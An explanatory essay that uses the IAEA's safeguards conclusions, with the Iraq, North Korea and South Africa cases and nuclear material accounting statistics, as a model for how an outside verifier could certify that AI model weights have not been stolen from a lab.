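# The IAEA's broader conclusion as a model for certifying that AI model weights have not been stolen

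## What the broader conclusion is and what a counterpart for AI labs would claim

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that checks whether countries keep their nuclear material out of weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of inspections, bookkeeping of uranium and plutonium, cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and analysis at headquarters. Each year the Agency's staff, the Secretariat, report their conclusions on each country to its Board of Governors. For 75 countries in 2024, they concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which the Agency calls the broader conclusion. The most important word is "all", because it covers both the material that a country reported to the IAEA and any that it did not. In effect, the Agency judges that those 75 countries had no secret stock and no secret plant.

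A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. If governments make agreements about advanced AI, each will want to know whether an unauthorized copy has left the other side's laboratories, and an outside body, the verifier, may have to certify that none has. Like the IAEA, the verifier would have to state that something did not happen, from evidence that is always incomplete.

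### What states promise and what the IAEA can check

The duty to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates this requirement to the treaty's entry into force in 1970. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, as the Arms Control Association points out, but all five have signed voluntary agreements that open selected civilian sites to the IAEA.

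A comprehensive agreement gives the Agency a right, and also an obligation, to see that safeguards cover all "source or special fissionable material" in the state's peaceful activities. That means, roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* comes with an account of the procedure. The state first hands in a report of its nuclear material, and inspectors verify it, which gives them an opening inventory. After that the state keeps reporting and the inspectors keep checking, much as an auditor follows a company's stock ledger. (Material too raw or impure for fuel fabrication or enrichment stays outside most of this. The state has to report certain exports and imports of it.)

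Nuclear material is declared if the state has reported it to the Agency, and undeclared if the state should have reported it but did not. Activities can also be undeclared, such as enriching uranium in a building the Agency does not know about. A state's declaration must be both correct, meaning that what the state reported is true, and complete, meaning that the state reported everything it should have.

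Suppose a state declares 100 fuel assemblies at a reactor. Inspectors can count and measure them, and if they find 100 assemblies of the stated kind, the declaration is correct. But the count doesn't show whether the declaration is complete, because the state could have another ten assemblies in a warehouse elsewhere in the country. Inspectors can test correctness by checking each item on the state's list, but they have no such list for testing completeness, because they are looking for items the state left out.

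Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA has the authority to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, but it has few tools for checking completeness. After the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme and other cases, the Board approved a model text in 1997 for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that brings one into force must give the Agency more information and let inspectors into more places. No state has to sign one, so the IAEA's conclusions are stronger for some states than for others.

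### Three findings and the conclusion drawn from them

The Secretariat draws the broader conclusion only for a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and only after making three findings, which the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* lists:

1. "No indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful nuclear activities." As far as the Agency can tell, the state did not take reported material and use it for something else.
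2. No indication of undeclared production or processing at declared sites. A state could, for example, put unreported uranium into a reactor that inspectors visit regularly and make plutonium that never appears in the books.
3. "No indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in the state as a whole, including places that the state has never mentioned.

An indication here is evidence that the Agency judges would give rise to a safeguards concern. An isolated discrepancy in the accounts is not yet an indication, but staff must address every discrepancy they find before drawing any conclusion.

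To make the findings, the staff check whether everything they know about the state is consistent. This includes the state's own accounts and declarations, the results of the Agency's inspections, and other information, such as open publications or information from third parties. They also check whether the state provided the information and access it was required to.

If this work finds no problem with declared material or declared sites, but the evaluation of the state as a whole is still going on, the Secretariat issues a narrower conclusion, that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The broader conclusion has "all" in place of "declared". The narrower conclusion is not an accusation. Ukraine receives it because conditions outside Ukrainian control keep inspectors from some of the material, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

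States without an Additional Protocol can get only the narrower conclusion. Other agreements carry still more limited wording. Here is how the 190 states in which the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024 divide up:

| Agreements in force | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
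| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | No conclusion | 15 |
| Agreements on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
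| Voluntary agreements (the five nuclear-weapon states) | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow | 5 |

By the IAEA's count, 182 of the 190 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols. The 75 and the 61 add up to only 136. A table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) shows that the missing state had an Additional Protocol but got no conclusion at all because of its small quantities protocol.

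A small quantities protocol suspends most of the usual procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. The original 1974 version suspended even the state's initial report and the Agency's right to verify anything there. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and revised the text, but some states kept the old version. The IAEA still drew conclusions for them for 2023, but stopped for 2024 because it decided that conclusions it had no right to verify were not credible. It gave no sign of having found anything wrong in the 15 countries affected.

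The figures for 2025 hardly differ: the European Union's statement, which it gave at the Board's meeting in June 2026, puts them at 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The Agency's own document is the Safeguards Statement for 2025, which the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) identifies as GOV/2026/24. An Arabic news report on it, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, has the same two numbers and several more. The IAEA again applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of them with comprehensive agreements and 138 of these with Additional Protocols. It drew the narrower conclusion for 32 states without a Protocol, and the number with the outdated small quantities text fell to 11. (That leaves one of the 182 over. It is presumably Iran, where the Agency could draw no conclusion about material at several facilities.)

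States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion. Once the IAEA has drawn it and made the necessary arrangements, it moves the state to integrated safeguards, under which it can inspect declared sites less often and less intensively. Spent reactor fuel, for example, is of little use for making a bomb without a secret plant to extract the plutonium, so if the IAEA is confident that no such plant exists, it can check the fuel less often. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* counts 70 states under integrated safeguards. The IAEA Director General's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists the kind of conclusion a state has among the factors that determine how much effort goes into detecting each possible route to a weapon. A mistaken conclusion is therefore more harmful than it looks, because part of the later inspection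 effort depends on it.

### Why this is a judgement and not a proof

The Secretariat reports that its staff found no indication of three kinds of problem, and concludes "on this basis" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. That conclusion is a claim about the world, and the evidence does not logically entail it. A state with a hidden enrichment plant would produce the same three findings as a state with no plant, for as long as the plant stayed hidden.

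People who report the conclusion tend to leave out this step. Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time for 2024, and Le7tv's *Morocco Earns Highest IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Assurance* (2025), which relays a press release from the country's nuclear regulator, describes the IAEA as "certifying the absence of undeclared nuclear activities". That wording has some basis, since the Agency itself writes of "increased assurance of the absence" of such activities. But assurance comes in degrees, and a reader told that absence is certified will probably consider the matter settled.

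The quality of the IAEA's search entitles it to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, rather than only that it found none. Its treatment of states without an Additional Protocol makes this fairly explicit. Staff look for signs of undeclared material and activities in those states too, but even if they find none, the IAEA draws only the narrower conclusion, because without the Protocol's measures it cannot give credible assurance about the state as a whole. Two states with equally clean results can therefore receive different conclusions only because inspectors were able to see more in one of them.

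### Model weights and why their loss matters

A model's weights are the numbers in its neural network, often hundreds of billions of them. To train the model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights until its outputs become useful. The trained weights and a comparatively short description of the network's layout make up the model. The weights are stored as ordinary data, so a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and someone could send it out of the building over a steady gigabit-per-second connection in under five hours.

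A rival company that obtains the weights avoids the high cost of training and can study the model to improve its own. A state may also gain a capability, in cyber operations for instance, that it could not build itself, or not as soon. Anyone with the weights can use the model without the developer's permission. A developer normally runs the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and the holder can retrain that copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. Recovering the stolen file would not solve the problem, since the thief may have made more copies.

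Suppose two governments agree to keep models above some level of capability under tight control, and one of them complies at some cost to its own companies. If a laboratory in the other country then loses its weights to a third state or a criminal group, the compliant government faces the capability that the agreement was meant to contain, held by someone the agreement doesn't bind. It also has trouble telling whether the weights were stolen, because the other government could pass them to an ally and later report a burglary, or report nothing. The word of that government or its laboratory would not be enough, so a verifier is needed.

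### The counterpart claim

The equivalent of the IAEA's sentence would be: nobody made an unauthorised copy of these weights in this period.

The claim is about the weights themselves, so a competitor who trains an imitation on a model's answers has not stolen weights in this sense, because the imitation's weights are different numbers. The claim also covers only a given period, which makes it weaker than the IAEA's broader conclusion. The broader conclusion covers all the nuclear material that exists, so a secret stock of plutonium left over from ten years ago would make this year's conclusion false. But this year's claim about weights would be true even if a thief had copied them last year and was still running the model.

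The three findings carry over reasonably well to AI laboratories. A verifier could look for signs that a recorded copy had left the laboratory's control, signs of unrecorded copying on declared systems, and signs of copies or routes for removing weights that appear in no record, such as a forgotten backup or a contractor's server. If the verifier had completed only the first two searches, it could still make a narrower statement, such as "the declared copies remained under the laboratory's control". As with the IAEA's narrower conclusion, readers would have to notice that this covers only declared copies.

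Completeness is harder to establish for an AI lab than for a state under IAEA safeguards in one respect. A government that has built a secret enrichment plant knows about it, so a false declaration is usually a lie, though occasionally a clerical error. A lab can declare in good faith that its weights have not been stolen and be wrong because the thief hid the theft, so its sincerity is poor evidence. On the other hand, a lab that fears a theft has its own reasons to investigate, and may open its records far more willingly than a government with something to hide. It is uncertain how much this helps, because the lab may become less willing once it discovers a theft and has to answer to customers, investors and a government.

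## Why checking declarations was not enough: safeguards from 1991 to 1997

For the first twenty years of comprehensive agreements, the IAEA mostly checked what states had told it. Between 1991 and 1993, this proved inadequate in three countries. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside its declared activities, North Korea's declaration did not match the samples inspectors took there, and South Africa had to convince the Agency that it had declared everything it had ever made. By 1997 the Agency had new instructions from its Board and a new legal text.

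### Iraq: correct accounts and a hidden programme

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, but before the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA's knowledge of its nuclear work came from inspections twice a year at one declared site, the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, according to Thome (1992), who later served on the IAEA team for Iraq. A participant in the post-war inspections, in recollections published by the US national laboratory PNNL, says that earlier inspectors went under heavy escort to only two or three facilities there. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high protected the site against air attack, and the inspectors did not know what was going on behind them.

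This narrow focus rested on a principle that Gruemm, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, set out after Israel bombed Iraq's Tamuz reactor in 1981. Gruemm held that inspectors should not speculate about a state's intentions but should allow for diversion everywhere, much as airport guards treat every passenger as a possible carrier of weapons. The rule was fair and protected the Agency from charges of bias, but inspectors applied it only to what states declared.

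After the war, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear holdings in full. On 19 April 1991 Iraq replied that it had no prohibited nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted to what it had already reported to the IAEA, plus a peaceful research programme, as the former inspector David Kay recalls in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq left out its enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat and its weapons research, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

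Those plants used electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter isotope, uranium-235, which bombs need, lands in a different collector from the heavier uranium-238. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that eight large separators were in limited operation at Tarmiya at the time of the war, with preparations under way for 17 more. Iraq later said it had made only 685 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 3% at Tarmiya, and 640 grams at 7.2% at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had been visiting. Davis and Kay estimated that the programme nonetheless employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991.

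The IAEA's accounts of declared material were correct, but they showed none of this. Inspectors found after the war that the highly enriched fuel for Iraq's two research reactors appeared to be intact. Iraq ran its secret programme on undeclared material and equipment, so counting the reactor fuel more often or more precisely would not have helped. *The Process of Drawing Safeguards Conclusions*, an IAEA training lecture by Stevens (2011), says that traditional safeguards were based on the assumption that a state declares everything.

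Far stronger powers did not quickly produce a full picture either. During the second inspection campaign, Iraq kept the team out of an army barracks where it was hiding enrichment equipment. The team had gone there because of overhead images supplied by other governments. The NTI counts 30 campaigns between May 1991 and October 1997. After four years of these unusually intrusive inspections, Iraq was still hiding more than 500,000 pages of documents. It handed them over, along with 17 tonnes of special steel, after General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

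### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declared history

Inspectors found nothing at Iraq's declared sites that pointed to the hidden ones, but in North Korea they found such evidence through chemical analysis.

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. In reprocessing, an operator dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, leaving radioactive liquid waste. The mix of isotopes in the plutonium depends on how the reactor irradiated the fuel, and traces of the plutonium stay in the waste. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should therefore match each other and the reactor's history.

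North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its first inventory, the initial report. It declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said came from damaged fuel rods that it had reprocessed in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) recounts that the results began to conflict with this account in July. The plutonium did not have the composition that the declared irradiation history implied, and the waste matched neither the plutonium nor the claim of a single campaign.

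Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council in a briefing that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch implied that North Korea had both plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested several reprocessing campaigns instead of one. The IAEA could not determine from it whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

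The Agency decided to look for the missing waste because plutonium is much easier to hide. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The USA supplied satellite images, according to an IAEA text on a United Nations website, and these drew attention to two places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. One was a building that IAEA officials had visited on 14 September 1992. Their hosts told them that it had one storey, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since concealed. The other place had the layout of a waste store. Pictures from that autumn showed earth covering the site, trees and shrubs being planted, and the road disappearing.

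Blix first asked for an informal visit, since a North Korean minister had earlier invited officials to see sites whether or not the initial report listed them. North Korea objected to sampling and said both sites were military. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which comprehensive agreements allow when information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough for the Agency to do its job. The IAEA had never before used this procedure for an undeclared site. The Board reviewed the evidence in closed session and on 25 February called access "essential and urgent". On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

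On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its agreement, because it refused access, and that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium, since the refusal had blocked the test that might have settled the matter. Later summaries often describe a firmer finding. For example, Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, writes that the Agency found that the country had failed to declare a quantity of plutonium.

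North Korea restated its answer in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1995). It said that the IAEA had based its calculation on average fuel, whereas the plutonium came from damaged rods that needed their own calculation, and that in February 1993 inspectors had conceded a possible error. It also said that its scientists had poured the solution from an experiment into the waste tank in 1975. Neither explanation is absurd, since damaged rods might well differ from the average and old solution would contaminate a sample. But the letter does not address the evidence for several campaigns, and samples from the two sites could have supported North Korea's version as easily as refuted it.

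The letter also called the images forgeries, denied that the Secretariat had any right to use another state's intelligence, and claimed that developing countries on the Board had voted the idea down in December 1991 and February 1992. Whether or not that was true, the Board adopted its resolution of 25 February 1993 without a vote after seeing the images. The dispute over the plutonium continued after the inspections ended. North Korea declared its withdrawal from the NPT again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

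### South Africa: reconstructing fifteen years of production

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September. It had been making highly enriched uranium, the kind used in nuclear weapons, since 1978. The IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. A team of senior safeguards staff therefore had to find out how much the country had produced and whether the inventory included all of it.

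They began with the uranium-235. Enrichment does not create any. It moves uranium-235 from one part of the material to another, leaving an enriched product and a larger quantity of depleted uranium, the tails. So over the life of the plant:

*uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses*

If the feed, tails and losses are known, the equation gives the amount that must be in the product, and an undeclared stock would appear as a shortfall in the declared product. The first calculation showed an apparent discrepancy, but the tails were the least reliable figure in it. The plant's managers saw little financial value in depleted uranium and had no formal programme for measuring it. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that supervised the dismantling of South Africa's weapons, adds that the tails filled more than 270 cylinders and held far more uranium-235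 than the highly enriched uranium did.

Suppose, for example, that 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 went into a plant and the tails hold 1,500 kilograms, give or take 4%. If there were no losses, the product should contain 500 kilograms, give or take 60. A small relative error in measuring the unwanted tails thus makes the estimate of the product uncertain by more than twice the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

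The team therefore also asked how much the plant could have produced. The operating records showed electricity consumption since 1980, when each part of the plant was running, and how much feed and product were registered. To hide a year's production, someone would have had to falsify all of these consistently. The team checked the records at random and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. They also measured the uranium, collected environmental samples and visited places they chose themselves. The records agreed with each other and with the declared output, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). It was partly luck that the records still existed, because many went back to the mid-1970s and a comprehensive agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years.

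In September 1992, the uranium-235 balances for both of South Africa's enrichment plants still showed apparent discrepancies. South Africa also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect the identity of the suppliers. The team wrote that it had "found no evidence" of anything missing from the inventory that South Africa had declared, which left readers to judge how thorough the search had been.

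Six months later, the finding faced a severe test when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT. The team had not known this. South Africa had built six weapons and parts of a seventh.

During its 1992 visit, before the announcement, the team had acted on information it had received and asked to see Vastrap, an Air Force target range in the Kalahari desert. It found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Its hosts said that the Air Force used the building for storage and as a workshop, and the team reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. South Africa had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s, and Stumpf says that in 1987 it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them. This was presumably the building the inspectors visited.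 The team's statement was still true, because South Africa had abandoned the site without conducting a test.

The finding about the inventory also remained valid. The South Africans had melted down the weapons and returned the last of the highly enriched uranium to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the agreement entered into force. The inventory therefore included the material, though not the weapons it came from. Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to mention the weapons, because the NPT's obligations apply only from the day a state joins and the General Conference had asked about materials and facilities, not about finished programmes. That seems to be a correct reading of the request, but it means that a country could answer completely without disclosing that it had once built nuclear weapons.

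Once the weapons programme was public, the team compared the corporation's records of uranium sent to the weapons makers and uranium returned, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. It also rechecked many thousands of operating records. The corporation supplied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant, among other things, and the discrepancy in that plant's balance shrank substantially. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team's verdict changed from "found no evidence" to "it is reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared.

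This statement is stronger than the 1992 one because it is about the uranium and not only about the search. It is still not a finding that the inventory was complete. The discrepancy at the second plant, which made only low enriched uranium, remained unresolved, and the team had given it lower priority. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme. South Africa had also finished destroying the programme's documents on 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk spoke.

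### What the Board changed

The Board did not wait for all three cases to run their course. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that the IAEA may ensure, under comprehensive agreements, that all nuclear material in peaceful activities is under safeguards, and that it may carry out special inspections. That June it dealt with Romania, whose new government had disclosed that its predecessor broke the safeguards agreement. (Nobody would have had to detect anything there, since a change of regime did the work.)

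At the end of 1993 the Secretariat began Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and the two years it was meant to take. The programme divided possible improvements into those the Agency could make under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. The first group included environmental sampling, remote monitoring and, most importantly, a change in how the Agency evaluated information. It had been assessing each facility separately, but would now consider everything it knew about a state and check whether the information made sense as a whole.

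In March 1995 the Board gave the new aim its standard wording, which Stevens quotes. Safeguards should let the Agency verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations", and so provide credible assurance that no material is diverted from declared activities and that there are no undeclared activities. The measures that needed new authority became the Model Additional Protocol. The Board approved it on 15 May 1997 according to the IAEA's official history, or on 13 May according to the memoir of Mohamed ElBaradei, who became Director General that year.

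### The dispute over legal authority

Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether the IAEA had the right to judge the completeness of a state's declarations before the Additional Protocol, because needing a new agreement to look for undeclared material could suggest that it did not. The question matters for every state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Protocol.

The argument is about how to read the sentence that gives the Agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities, "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, published in Arms Control Today, Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, bases her case on the word "all". When governments negotiated the text in 1970–71, they rejected one government's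 proposal to limit safeguards to the material that a state reported. The Board then acted on the broad reading in South Africa and North Korea, well before anyone drafted a Protocol. In her view, the Protocol added tools for a task that the Agency already had. The Secretariat and Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, share this view.

The international lawyer Dan Joyner replies in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* that the other half of the sentence limits the first. The agreement sets out detailed procedures for checking what a state declares, but only one, the special inspection, for checking anything beyond that. He argues that it would be odd for the drafters to give the Agency a large responsibility but the tools for only half of it, so its authority goes no further than its tools. For two decades both states and IAEA officials acted on this understanding.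 The Board cannot change a treaty by resolution, since each agreement is a contract between the Agency and one state. He adds that on Rockwood's reading a state could reduce the Agency's powers by accepting the Protocol, because the Protocol regulates access that would otherwise have no limit.

Rockwood reports that some member states raised similar objections in the debates of 2012–13. They said that the Board's decisions concerned particular countries, or were only chairmen's summaries, and that no one can prove a negative. Some accepted that the Agency may follow up signs of undeclared activity but not that it may look for them. Russia worried that evaluating states as a whole would let in political and subjective judgements. Rockwood answers that comprehensive agreements are the same in substance everywhere, that the Board had handled even Iraq's non-compliance through such a summary,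 and that the Agency is unlikely to find undeclared activity if it may not look for it. She concedes that no system gives absolute assurance.

The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Joyner accepts that a special inspection can reach undeclared material. He describes it as something for which the Agency secures the state's permission, but according to the official history he quotes, the Board can override a refusal if it decides that the inspection is urgent and essential. The two sides still disagree about how far the Agency may search before that point, and whether it may withhold its approval in the meantime. Rockwood has the better argument about aim, because Joyner's post does not explain the rejected proposal. Joyner's argument about means is stronger, because if the general duty already gave the Agency a right of access wherever it had doubts, it is hard to see why governments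 spent years negotiating the Protocol.

A drafter of an agreement on AI models can avoid most of this quarrel by stating in the text that the verifier judges whether a lab's report is complete, may search without prior suspicion, and may decline to issue a conclusion. The IAEA had to argue for these powers after its agreements were signed, with states that had reasons to resist.

### What a lab's report of no incidents leaves open

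A verifier who checks a lab's report of no incidents this year against its security logs, and finds every entry accurate, is in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha. The logs cover only the systems the lab monitors, so they would still be accurate if a thief had copied the weights from an unmonitored backup. Before spending more effort on the logs, the verifier should ask which systems could hold or reach the weights without producing logs, and should choose some of the places to examine without the lab's help. The Iraqi case also suggests setting up a protected way for employees to come forward, because inspectors there learned some facts only after a defection.

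Inspectors in North Korea tested the country's report by comparing two products of the same process, and the mismatch showed that something was missing. A verifier could similarly compare a lab's own record of outgoing data with the network provider's measurements. If the provider counted several terabytes more than the lab did, the report is incomplete or one of the records is wrong. Matching records would be weaker evidence than matching nuclear samples, though, because copying a file leaves nothing like 200 cubic metres of waste, and an intruder may be able to erase the traces it does leave. The verifier's right to investigate a mismatch also needs to be agreed before the first one appears. A lab may have honest reasons to refuse an investigation, such as protecting customers' secrets or classified work, but an outsider cannot tell these from dishonest ones.

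South Africa comes closest to the case a verifier would hope for, a cooperative subject with a past to account for. The records that made the reconstruction possible survived by chance. Companies routinely delete logs to save storage, so an agreement has to set how long a lab keeps them. It also has to cover logs that seem unimportant, because the worst gap in South Africa's nuclear accounting came from material that managers thought worthless. The verifier should also word its questions carefully. South Africa was asked about materials and facilities, and its answer left out six bombs. Similarly, a lab that reports "no incidents" may mean only that it confirmed no theft, so the verifier should also ask for any alerts the lab closed without finding a cause.

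## Step 1: define what must be absent

Before searching, a verifier has to decide what would count as a finding, and that choice determines whether anyone can judge absence at all. No inspector could show that a plant that dissolves hundreds of tonnes of used reactor fuel a year has never lost a gram of plutonium, but inspectors can at least partly determine whether it has lost enough for a bomb.

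### How much would matter, and how soon

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for processing losses. The IAEA (2015) counted more than 193,500 significant quantities under safeguards worldwide at the end of 2014.

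Some critics think the thresholds are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a report from NPEC, a US non-proliferation institute, reprints estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a builder with little technical capability needs 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon and a highly capable one needs 3 kg. If the estimates are right, a state could take enough plutonium for a bomb and stay below the threshold.

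The second part of the definition is time. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, plutonium still inside used fuel one to three months, and low enriched uranium three to twelve months. The IAEA's goals for detecting a sudden diversion roughly follow these times. The 2001 edition of its glossary sets them at one month for ready-to-use plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The IAEA may allow itself more time in a state that has the broader conclusion.

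For weights, the smallest amount that matters is one working copy, because its holder can make more. If the verifier assumes, as the IAEA does, that the other side has prepared everything else in advance (here, the chips and the engineers), the thief can run the model as soon as the files are loaded. According to an analysis published by the Belfer Center, timely detection is probably unrealistic even for separated plutonium, since a state could remove it in the time it takes to move a container out of storage. A verifier of weights cannot expect to raise the alarm before the thief runs the model, so its deadline for detecting a theft has to be based on something else, such as how soon the other government needs to know that the agreement has failed.

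### What a plant's books can show

To find out whether a plant has lost material, inspectors use the plant's accounts. At the end of each period, usually a year, the operator measures everything on hand and calculates:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

For countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, the amount is almost never zero. Powder sticks in the equipment, plutonium ends up in scrap and waste that are hard to measure, and every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a shortfall must be before they treat it as a possible diversion.

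A study on file with the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, projected that the largest future plants would handle 8,000 to 10,000 kg of plutonium a year. When a plutonium reprocessing plant compares its records with its measured inventory, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1%. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, that is a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, the calculated shortfall or surplus will exceed 80 kg about one year in three.

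Suppose the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years. With normally distributed errors, they must then set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If someone removes exactly 132 kg, errors will push the measured shortfall above the line half the time and below it the other half. To trigger the alarm with 95% probability, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. That makes about 3.3 standard deviations in all, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. For smaller losses, the same calculation gives:

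| Plutonium removed during the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

The second row is the important one because it shows that taking enough plutonium for one bomb raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%. A year without an alarm is therefore almost no evidence about whether someone took that much.

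Calculations for real plants give similar results. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of MIT calculated a figure of 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant in 1990. A loss of that size would set off the alarm 19 times out of 20. Lyman's own reading, that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened, is slightly wrong, because a measured shortfall of half that size would already set off the alarm.

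The IAEA knew that it could not detect 8 kg this way, and for a time it judged its accounting at such plants by what the instruments could detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the Agency lowered the standard until existing safeguards could meet it. The objection is fair if the larger figure replaces the smaller one. A verifier should publish both the amount that is dangerous and the amount inspectors would notice. Someone who reads only that a plant met its accounting goal can't tell that the goal was set at 30 bombs' worth of material.

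One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. The example plant handles about 154 kg a week, so a 1% error is only 1.5 kg, and a sudden loss of about 5 kg would be detected with 95% probability. Bean (2007), in *Aqueous Processing Material Accountability Instrumentation*, a survey for the US Department of Energy, describes such near-real-time accounting as the way existing plants keep their cumulative uncertainty under control. Kuperman and colleagues are less confident. A full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so a weekly balance has to rely on rougher measurements of material still in the pipes. Frequent balances also help less against slow theft. Someone who takes 150 grams a week has 8 kg after a year, but each week's loss is only a tenth of the weekly error. Adding up the weekly balances does not solve this, because even if the weekly errors are independent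 and partly cancel out, they come to about 11 kg over the year. That is more than the thief took, and the chance of an alarm is only about 18%. A badly calibrated tank makes detection harder still, because it gives the same error every week and those errors do not cancel out.

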